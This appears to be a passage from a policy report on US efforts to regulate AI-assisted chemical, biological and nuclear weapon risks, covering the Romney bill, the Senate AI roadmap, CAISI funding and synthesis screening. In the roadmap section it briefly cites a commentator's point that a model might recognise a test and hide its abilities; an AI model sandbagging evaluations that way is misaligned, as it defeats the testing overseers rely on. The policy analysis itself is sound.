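The biggest change was to the last step. Instead of applying for a licence, the invented company would run a test designed by the new office and send in the results with a notice that it planned to release the model. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the safeguards, and could prohibit the release if it found that the company had not sufficiently mitigated the risks. The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

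In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Hassan's office, the sponsors called this a "take-home test" with a "presumption of approval". The second phrase isn't in the bill, but it fairly describes the new default, which would let a company go ahead unless the office stopped it. The bill doesn't expressly make the company wait for the review to finish, although the Commerce Department could set timelines by regulation. That gap would matter most for open-weight models, because a ban after publication would be useless.

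The bill also made uplift part of the test. The office would have to set a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without a covered frontier model, and the test would measure any increase above it. This is close to what Alexander Titus had asked for at the doomsday forum. New covered models wouldn't raise the baseline, but smaller models would count towards it, so a covered model would seem to add less if smaller ones became good at biology. The bill doesn't specify whether the "person" is a beginner or a trained virologist, and later studies suggest the test's result could differ a lot between them.

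### The case for a weapons-only law

The sponsors argued that a narrow law would protect the country without slowing American companies. Their framework would regulate only the largest models and only for extreme risks, and they wrote that it would complement proposals on other AI problems. A narrow law is probably also easier to agree on, since senators who disagree about bias or copyright can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make nerve gas. The government is also better placed than private companies to do some of the testing, because the Energy Department can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against classified designs that companies can't use.

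In a report quoted by Roll Call, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that AI advances faster than policymaking and that models spread quickly, so a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late. The bill's schedule supports his argument. The office would have had a year to design its test, so even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Romney introduced it, the test might not have been ready until December 2025, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections.

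MIRI thought the framework was a good first step but too narrow. It wanted developers to test whether a model might act dangerously on its own, including during training and internal use, when no outsider has access to it. It also wanted external audits so that companies would not be evaluating their own models. The sponsors adopted neither suggestion. The bill prohibits the office from requiring tests for any risk other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and developers run the tests themselves. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore overstated the bill's scope by saying that the bill guarded against "misalignment" as well as misuse.

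### Is computing power the right trigger?

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most biological design tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had warned that these models are so small that limits on computing power do little to control them, and that many of their developers are scattered and non-commercial. Training ESM3, a leading protein model from June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The senators mentioned bioengineering in their second condition, but a model had to meet both conditions, so a dangerous biology model below the threshold would not have been covered.

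Changing "and" to "or" would make the law too broad, because it would then cover a graduate student's small protein model. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, which would have been a compromise. The senators left it out and gave no reason in the letter or the bill. The omission has become more important as biological design tools have improved. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) describes tools that are gaining predictive power and speeding up the cycle in which biologists design, build and test.

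For chatbots, any fixed computing threshold goes out of date. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in April 2024 would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. It could be just as dangerous but fall well below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which the legal research group LawAI mentioned in its comments on a California policy report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

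The sponsors had anticipated some of this. They promised in April to re-evaluate the threshold regularly, and the bill told the Commerce Department to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models can do. But the compute needed to reach a given capability would halve three times in two years, and Congress would apparently still have had to change the law. MIRI's suggestion to let the regulator change the threshold would have worked better.

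There is still a good argument for starting with computing power, because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. LawAI called thresholds imperfect but "useful and necessary" for tailoring laws. The bill used computing power to decide which models had to be tested, and then tested what those models could do. That partly answers Andrew Ng's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger, and is close to Yoshua Bengio's idea of using computing power as a first warning sign. It does not address the risk from small models that fall below the threshold and so never have to be tested.

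### Whether the rules would favour large firms

IBM opposed licensing altogether. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, had told participants at a Schumer briefing that the country didn't need it. Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, told reporters in June 2024 that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. Liability works reasonably well when the damage is limited and somebody can pay for it. But a biological attack could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, and the victims would have to prove that a particular model had helped.

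Licensing also puts startups at a disadvantage, because a large company can more easily pay for lawyers and wait out a few months' delay. The sponsors wrote in April that new rules must "not bar new entrants", and repeated this in the bill. Moran said they had also listened to the technology industry while drafting it. Replacing the licence with a presumption of approval would have reduced the burden, and a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can probably also afford a test.

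The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, or trains it further for a particular purpose. A five-person startup that adapted a large open-weight model for dentists might have had to run the federal weapons test before selling its version. The rule makes some sense, because people can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, but someone planning an attack would ignore it. The sponsors could have exempted harmless changes.

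Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. This would exempt the dental startup, but also a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model.

### The evidence in the senators' letter

The senators cited Rocco Casagrande's statement to the doomsday forum, studies of chatbots and biology, and a researcher who had got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb. They also cited RAND's 2023 interim report. They should have mentioned RAND's final report, which had a null result and had been out for almost three months by then.

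The senators admitted that a determined person, particularly one with expertise, could find much of the information online. They answered that a chatbot gathers it in one place for people without expertise, which is roughly what Tristan Harris had argued against Mark Zuckerberg. That was plausible, but none of the evidence in the letter measured how much difference it made.

Thin evidence about existing models is a weaker objection to a law about future ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) accepted that even the most powerful models weren't yet capable enough to pose such risks, but still favoured deciding in advance what precautions to take if a model reached a dangerous capability. The bill worked similarly, and a model that added nothing to the baseline should have passed the office's test. But that depended on the office designing a good test,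 which researchers were still struggling to do in 2026.

### What happened to the bill

Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that a law was unlikely that year because "we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee two weeks before the Congress ended. AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists introduction as the only action. The bill lapsed in January 2025, the same month that Romney, who hadn't run again, left the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress, but the remaining sponsors do not seem to have reintroduced it.

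The most similar later bill was Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing advanced models in 2023. The 2025 bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, one of the options in the 2024 framework. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but covers many more risks, including loss of control and threats to civil liberties and competition. Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate large developers, told Reason (2025) that the bill would create "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

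The narrower approach returned in September 2026, when Ted Cruz said he was working with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By early December, there were three other proposals to give a Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models, as Romney's bill would have done, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

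## What the Senate Roadmap Wanted Funded

The AI Working Group's May 2024 roadmap put its most concrete proposals about weapons in lists of things for Congress to fund, whereas Romney's group wanted a regulator. Four of those funding requests relate to CBRN weapons. Congress never passed the emergency spending bill that the group's four senators had in mind, but agencies did some of the work with money from elsewhere.

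### Two lists of requests

The roadmap's $32 billion a year was for "(non-defense) AI innovation" (page 5). The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which proposed in 2021 that non-defence spending on AI research double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted the Appropriations Committee to reach that level through the ordinary budget, and to draft emergency legislation to fill the gap until then. One of its priorities for filling the gap (pages 5 to 7) is money for NIST, including "AI testing and evaluation infrastructure and the U.S. AI Safety Institute" (page 6).

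Page 7 has a separate list for defence. The senators supported funding it in "any emergency appropriations for AI" and gave no sum. The three items at the top concern weapons:

- "National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) testbeds and model evaluation tools".
- "Assessment and mitigation" of AI-enhanced CBRN threats by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, and other agencies.
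- Further advances in "AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis", together with safeguards against "dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens".

The $32 billion, the roadmap's best-known request, therefore did not cover these three items. Congress could have met that request in full through the ordinary budget, without writing an emergency bill, and NNSA's testbeds might still have received nothing.

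The word "emergency" has a budgetary meaning here. A 2023 law capped most defence and non-defence spending for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but spending designated as emergency doesn't count against the caps. Without that label, new money for AI would have had to come from other programmes.

The third item is the vaguest. It would have Congress fund work to speed up AI-assisted synthesis and to make it safer, without dividing the money between the two. It also doesn't mention synthesis screening, although that was the obvious safeguard and the White House had published a policy on it 16 days earlier.

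### What agencies had already started

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already given agencies most of these jobs, so the roadmap was partly a request to fund work in progress.

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, how AI might help counter them, and how the government should oversee the riskiest models. The department finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. It concluded that AI could, over time, make CBRN attacks easier to attempt or more likely to succeed. It also warned that gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security would matter more as more people used AI. The department based its findings on consultations with experts in government, companies and universities, so the report added little to the evidence on how much AI helps people make these weapons.

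The order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan and start building tools that test whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. The first item on the roadmap's defence list is similar but names only NNSA, not the whole department.

The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their March 2025 report found that existing biological design tools could design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus. But by September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had reported using an AI model to write genomes for working viruses, though these viruses infect only bacteria.

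The fourth task, on synthesis screening, went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

After President Trump revoked the order, the finished reports remained available and the Energy Department kept its tools, but agencies no longer had presidential instructions to continue the work.

### How NNSA tests a model for nuclear knowledge

An NNSA testbed is a secure place to run an AI model and question it about nuclear weapons. The clearest public list of its components is in a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. NNSA was to have computers for both classified and unclassified tests, automated sets of questions, an interface for human red-teamers, and a quick, legal way to move a company's model onto government machines.

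A company can't do this work alone, because it can't check the answers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. This information is legally called Restricted Data, and people need a security clearance to see it.

Suppose a tester has 100 questions, 60 with public answers and 40 with classified ones. The company can grade the 60. If the model gets six of the 40 right, only someone with a clearance can tell, and the fact that those six answers are correct is itself secret. The tester also can't type the 40 questions into an ordinary chatbot, because a well-aimed question reveals what matters in a design.

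On page 18, the roadmap encouraged the Energy Department and others to help developers stop models from "inadvertently leaking or reconstructing" classified information. Leaking is easier to prevent because a developer can keep secret documents out of the training data. Reconstructing a secret means deriving it from public physics and engineering, so there may be no single document to remove.

Secrecy also limits what the company learns from a test. Anthropic has worked with NNSA since early 2024, and it wrote in its Claude Opus 4 system card that the agency shares only high-level results and guidance. That may be enough to show that a model has a problem, but it gives the company little help in fixing it.

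NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company* reported on the project when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. In Anthropic's early tests on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but the test was small. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations.

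### Whether Congress paid

Schumer and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, tried to add an AI package to must-pass legislation after the November 2024 election. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the deal "didn't materialize" and that few AI measures got into that year's defence authorisation act. The 118th Congress ended a month later without passing any emergency appropriation for AI.

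NNSA did get $115 million from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget law of July 2025, for "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence". The wording best fits NNSA's own use of AI, which Charles McMillan had asked for at the ninth forum. It might also cover testing chatbots made by others, but it doesn't require such testing.

The defence authorisation acts have mostly dealt with other matters. The 2025 act set up pilot programmes on AI and biotechnology for national security, according to Axios, and an AI Security Center, which mainly works to protect AI systems from attack. The 2026 act has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found that many of them aim to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while others set standards for the systems it uses.

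One provision in the 2026 act comes fairly close to the roadmap's request for threat assessment. It creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, who must analyse the threats from advanced AI, including its use by adversaries, and develop ways to counter them. AI-assisted weapons would fit that task, though the committee's main subject is artificial general intelligence. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only every three months. By the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, there was no public sign that it existed. Its report is due on 31 January 2027.

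They also note that Congress used a defence authorisation act to expand the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons of mass destruction. So Congress can use these acts to support a serious programme against such weapons if enough members want one.

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 is unfinished. On 30 June, the House voted down the terms for debating its version by 224 to 198 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the full Senate had not yet passed its Armed Services Committee's version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The drafts cover autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI systems and adversaries' AI capabilities.

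The Department of Homeland Security may have moved further from its part of the request. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had led the department's work on AI and CBRN threats, but in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the office and moving its functions elsewhere.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute survived the change of government, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. His examples did not include nuclear weapons, probably because Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given the Energy Department the job of testing AI models for nuclear risks.

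The institute's funding has barely changed. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, shortly before the roadmap came out, and up to $10 million again for 2026. For 2025, Congress passed a full-year stopgap instead of a normal spending bill. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the 2026 wording, which requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million may go to expanding its work through CAISI.

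Both figures are in a statement that accompanies the spending law, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The law's text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the statement the same standing as one from a House and Senate conference committee, and agencies normally follow such statements closely.

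The roadmap also asked for money to repair NIST's buildings. The account that funds those repairs grew from $87.8 million in 2025 to $385.9 million in 2026, but two-thirds of the 2026 money was for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress.

The Trump administration has requested an increase for 2027, to $27 million for CAISI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including for national security threats. In the same budget, the administration would cut NIST's work on biotechnology measurement and standards by a third, from $57 million to $38 million, which is odd if biology is one of the main risks that CAISI has to measure.

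In June 2026 the same committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the president requested. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The House Science Committee's record of the meeting shows that members also gave CAISI the duty of tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own.

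Congress has not yet settled next year's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 spending bills on 12 November. Agencies are running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, as the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations on this budget by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so refusals don't hinder testing as they did in RAND's 2023 study.

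The institute works with NNSA mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024 to bring together AI testers from across the government. The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories joined at the start, along with the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments, so specialists with clearances can take part.

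The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to sign one. NIST also doesn't break down the 40 evaluations by subject, so outsiders can't tell how many dealt with biological or nuclear weapons, or what the testers found. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it leaves Congress with little information for deciding whether CAISI needs $10 million or $100 million.

### Synthesis screening since 2024

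Many large makers of synthetic DNA were already screening orders voluntarily, by comparing each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checking the customer. Companies that didn't screen were cheaper to run and were the obvious suppliers for an attacker to order from.

The White House framework of April 2024 tried to change this by setting rules for customers. From April 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that print DNA in the laboratory, only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework's screening rules. Suppliers would at first check stretches of 200 genetic letters. From October 2026 they would check stretches of 50, which would make it harder to get a dangerous gene past the check in pieces. The framework was cheap for the government and needed no new law. But it didn't apply to buyers without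 federal money, and it relied on suppliers to describe their own screening honestly.

The requirement had barely taken effect when President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research on 5 May 2025. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed in August without a new version.

In between, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposes stricter rules than the 2024 framework. It calls for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks, and for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wants suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company can't simply try another. These sensible improvements fix the framework's dependence on self-declaration, but they don't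 cover private buyers, and the plan isn't binding until agencies turn it into rules.

Congress could close that gap by regulating the suppliers, because such rules could apply to every order, whoever pays for it. A Senate bill of 29 January 2026, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department issue regulations on the security of DNA and RNA synthesis, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Commerce* index.

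The other half of the roadmap's request, for progress in AI-assisted synthesis, has had more support. This includes the biotechnology pilots in the 2025 defence act and the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The mission is an Energy Department programme that combines AI with the national laboratories' data and automated experiments, and biotechnology is one of its priorities.

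| Request in the roadmap | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency money for AI (pages 5–8) | Congress did not pass an emergency bill | Axios, on the failed package |
| NNSA testbeds and evaluation tools (page 7) | $115 million in 2025 for AI in nuclear missions, not specifically for testing; joint work with Anthropic | 2025 budget law; Defense Daily |
| Assessment and mitigation of CBRN threats (page 7) | Homeland Security report in 2024; Pentagon committee on advanced AI, with no budget of its own | Homeland Security report; Basumallik and colleagues |
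| AI-augmented synthesis (page 7) | Biotechnology pilots; Genesis Mission | Axios; 2025 executive order |
| Safeguards on synthesis (page 7) | Framework issued in 2024; White House missed its 2025 deadline to replace it; bill for regulations introduced in 2026 | May 2025 executive order; Congressional Record |
| NIST and the AI Safety Institute (page 6) | Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027, not yet decided | Federal Budget IQ; House Science Committee |

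## What the Senate Roadmap Proposed as Rules

Outside its funding lists, the roadmap has one paragraph on biological weapons, on page 19 in the national security chapter. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that AI could make bioweapons a greater danger, and that the technology therefore matters for the government's work on protecting the country from CBRN attacks. The group encouraged committees to consider the recommendations of two commissions, the NSCEB and the NSCAI, including those on keeping adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons programme.

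The paragraph contains no rule, so its value depends on what the commissions had recommended. The senators' other ideas for rules, on pages 16 to 20, concern powerful AI in general, but several would apply to a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### What the two commissions had recommended

The NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released. The report's first part, *Defending America in the AI Era*, warned that the government was not prepared for the threats that AI would create or make worse. It called for national security agencies to give biosecurity a higher profile and for a broader National Biodefense Strategy that considered, for example, how rivals might exploit genetic data. It also called for officials to warn people about the links between BGI, a large Chinese genetics company, and the Chinese government. None of these proposals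 would have limited what an AI developer could release.

The NSCEB's ideas about AI were newer but unfinished. In January 2024 its staff published NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024) ("AIxBio" is shorthand for AI combined with biotechnology). Three of the options dealt with risk:

- NIST could oversee an independent group of outside experts that would assess AI models for biological risks, quickly enough not to hold up harmless ones.
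- Research agencies, AI developers and scientific journals could agree on guidance for publishing the code of models that might do harm.
- Intelligence agencies could assess new threats and countermeasures every year, in an unclassified report with an optional secret annex.

Most of the other options would have promoted the technology through better data, remote-controlled laboratories and a Pentagon "sandbox" for trying out uses of AI in biotechnology. Congress included something similar to the sandbox in the 2025 defence act.

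The staff described all of these as ideas it was considering as it worked toward official recommendations. On AI and biology, the four senators were therefore referring committees to a draft written for a commission on which Senator Young sat. None of the options would have restricted what adversaries could buy, the one subject the senators had singled out.

### The NSCEB's final report

NSCEB published its official recommendations in April 2025, eleven months after the roadmap. Young was by then the commission's chair. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) mainly asked for at least $15 billion over five years to keep American biotechnology ahead of China's. It also cited State Department assessments that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and that some Chinese research may violate the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

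The first proposal would require American investors to notify the Treasury when they put money into certain kinds of Chinese biotechnology. The commission had heard that about a fifth of deals involving American investment in China don't report a value, so the government doesn't know how much is going there. President Biden's 2023 order on outbound investment covered chips, quantum technology and AI, but not biotechnology. Congress also left biotechnology out of the outbound investment rules it wrote into the 2026 defence act.

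The commissioners also wanted the Commerce Department to consider banning the sale of certain advanced biotechnology items to anyone in China. Officials normally judge each export by who is buying and why, but a buyer can lie about the purpose or pass the equipment on. A country-wide ban avoids that problem. They modeled this on the 2022 ban on selling advanced chip technology to China, which works because only a few companies, in allied countries, make the necessary machines.

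NSCEB admitted that biology is harder to control, because much of its value is in people, data and know-how that customs checks cannot stop. It wanted the department to choose specific items and to drop controls that stopped working. *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners*, another part of NSCEB's report, asked the State Department for a strategy to align such controls with those of allies, since a ban achieves little if a buyer can order the same machine elsewhere.

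The Commerce Department had already started. FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), from a Washington think tank, describes a January 2025 rule aimed at China's access to key components for its biotechnology sector. The rule covers some of the instruments that measure cells and proteins in great detail, partly because their data can train biological design tools. This is probably the closest the government has come to what the senators wanted. The rule may slow a state programme that needs new equipment, but it does not restrict a small group working inside the United States.

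For misuse more broadly, the commission proposed a single body, perhaps in the Commerce Department, to take over biosafety and biosecurity rules now scattered across agencies. Its duties would include licensing the highest-security laboratories and enforcing synthesis screening. NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* criticized the government for taking 13 years to update its screening guidance. In 2024, the commission's staff had suggested that NIST might test AI models, but the commission did not explicitly give that job to the new body. A committee that followed the senators' advice would have found rules for laboratories, investors and exporters, but very little for AI developers.

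CRS's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) explains that the NSCEB is an independent advisory commission within the legislative branch; its recommendations therefore take effect only if Congress or an agency acts on them.

### Rules based on what a model can do

The senators' main idea for regulating AI developers was a "capabilities-based" risk regime, which would depend on what a model can do. They noted that experts at the forums had suggested other triggers, such as the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, or the purpose of the system, but they preferred to use capabilities.

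Basing rules on capabilities was probably the right choice for weapons. A rule based on computing power would miss a small protein model that can design more dangerous toxins, as the framework from Romney's group would have. A rule based on purpose might class the model as drug-discovery software. A capabilities-based rule would apply as soon as testing revealed the ability.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the roadmap line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, was glad that the senators had chosen capabilities over use. But he thought overconfidence in tests was the most obvious way for the approach to go badly wrong. He listed more than a dozen ways a test could miss something a model can do. For example, the model might need a better prompt, a little more training, or a user who knows the subject. It might also recognise the test and hide its abilities.

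Who is using a model matters especially for weapons risk. NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) suggested that policymakers judge risk by the type of tool, the user's laboratory skill and the user's intentions. Rules based only on a model's capabilities leave out the last two, so a regulator would have to decide which users to consider when measuring how much a model helps someone make a weapon. The senators didn't address this, and Romney's later bill didn't settle it either.

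The Senate Roadmap accepted that tests might not be good enough yet and suggested using "proxy metrics" in the meantime. It gave no examples, but computing power is the obvious one, so it could still serve as a temporary trigger even though the Roadmap had passed over it.

A month later, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, worked this out in more detail. It proposed requiring an audit and a licence for any general-purpose model that met any one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data, or a certain score on a test of capability or risk. A developer would find it harder to stay below all of these than to stay below one. But specialised biology models could still fall below the size limits. The protein model ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and is also below the computing threshold,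 so even if the thresholds had applied to such models, only a test score could have triggered the requirements. For these models, the institute separately proposed that any system that might pose a CBRN threat go through a secure government test site before release.

### Testing, open release and sharing warnings

The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". Compliance was voluntary, and in May 2024 there was no agreed industry standard for how much help with a virus was too much. Anthropic and OpenAI each had its own policy.

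The senators asked committees to develop a framework specifying when the law should require testing. Someone would have to write that framework, and Congress would then have to pass a law, before any testing became mandatory. Mowshowitz pointed out that the senators hadn't settled whether the developer would do the testing, as in SB 1047, a California bill then under debate, or an outside evaluator or the government. The government would have to be involved in testing for nuclear weapons risks. He also noted that the senators treated release as the dangerous moment, although someone could steal a model before then.

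The Senate AI Roadmap asked committees to investigate the policy implications of releasing AI systems in different ways, from fully closed to fully open. It took no side in the argument over open-weight models between Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg, or in the later one between Yoshua Bengio and Martin Casado. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wanted developers to be legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to stop people from retraining their models for illegal purposes. It is unclear what would count as reasonable, but since people can undo safety training so cheaply, a court might conclude that the only effective measure was to keep the weights private.

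The senators also wanted committees to explore whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Banks, electricity companies and other industries use these centres to warn one another about attacks. If one AI company bans a customer who keeps asking how to make nerve gas, that customer can now open an account with a competitor, but a centre could pass on a warning. The Future of Life Institute's version would have been closer to a regulator, because it would have designated models of national security concern and received documents from their developers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an AI centre, to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure.

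### Export controls on models

The roadmap has a short item on when, "or if", the government should control the export of powerful AI systems. Such controls could keep an adversary from getting a model with dangerous biological knowledge, at least for a while.

The main difficulty is open release, because American export rules mostly don't apply to information anyone can freely obtain. A company could escape the controls by publishing its weights. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill, would have given the Commerce Department clear authority over exports of AI systems. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill only with an amendment to close this loophole.

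In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it.

### Treating a model like a nuclear secret

On page 20 of the roadmap, the senators asked committees for a way to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They suggested borrowing from the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data.

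Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The government must also own or control the information, so an official can't normally classify something a private company invented. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it needs neither a decision nor government ownership. It covers information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing materials such as plutonium, and using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information.

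The courts have never fully settled whether the Constitution allows this for private ideas. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Suppose tests show that a company's newly trained chatbot can plan a new pathogen as well as a leading expert. If Congress had copied the Restricted Data rules closely, the chatbot's weights would be classified from the moment training ended. Only people with security clearances could work on them, which would exclude most of the company's foreign researchers. The company would have to keep the weights in approved facilities, and publishing them would be a crime.

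The hardest question is whether the company could still sell access to the model. Under a strict version of the rule it could not, and a product with millions of harmless uses would leave the market because of one dangerous use. A milder version would protect only the weights, and the public could keep using a filtered chatbot on the company's servers. The milder version fits the senators' wording better, because they were worried about an adversary acquiring the system. But a competitor could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

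Timing is also a problem, because nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its weights, the way a physicist can tell by reading a page that it describes a bomb. A company might therefore hold legally secret weights for weeks before a test showed that they were secret. If it had already published them, they could no longer be kept secret.

Mowshowitz had not seen this idea before, and wondered whether everyone at OpenAI and Google DeepMind might need a clearance by 2027. He also raised a problem with existing law, under which a chatbot's answer may already be Restricted Data if it works out part of a bomb design from public physics, even if Congress never classifies the model.

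### How the senators worded their proposals

| Subject | What committees should do | What the senators left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons (page 19) | "consider" the two commissions' recommendations | Which ones |
| Capabilities-based regime (pages 16–17) | "consider" it | Which capabilities, and how much is too much |
| Open and closed release (pages 16–17) | "investigate" the implications | Whether to restrict open release |
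| Pre-deployment evaluation (page 17) | "develop an analytical framework" for when to require it | Who tests, and what happens if a model fails |
| ISAC (page 17) | "explore whether there is a need" | Who would run it |
| Export controls (page 20) | "develop a framework" for when, or if, to use them | Which models |
| Classification (page 20) | "develop a framework" for when to use it | Whether the public could still use the model |

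Even these verbs are softened, because the senators only "encourage" committees to do each of these things. Mowshowitz summed up the method as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something". The chapter on AI risks ends with six requests, and only the last is for legislation, which would be for research.

The senators could be firmer when they agreed. They wrote that they support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", and they endorsed the CREATE AI Act by name. They named no bill on weapons, although CRS's *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* lists three from the same Congress that dealt specifically with AI and biological threats (H.R. 4704, S. 2399 and S. 2346).

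### From the doomsday forum to the roadmap

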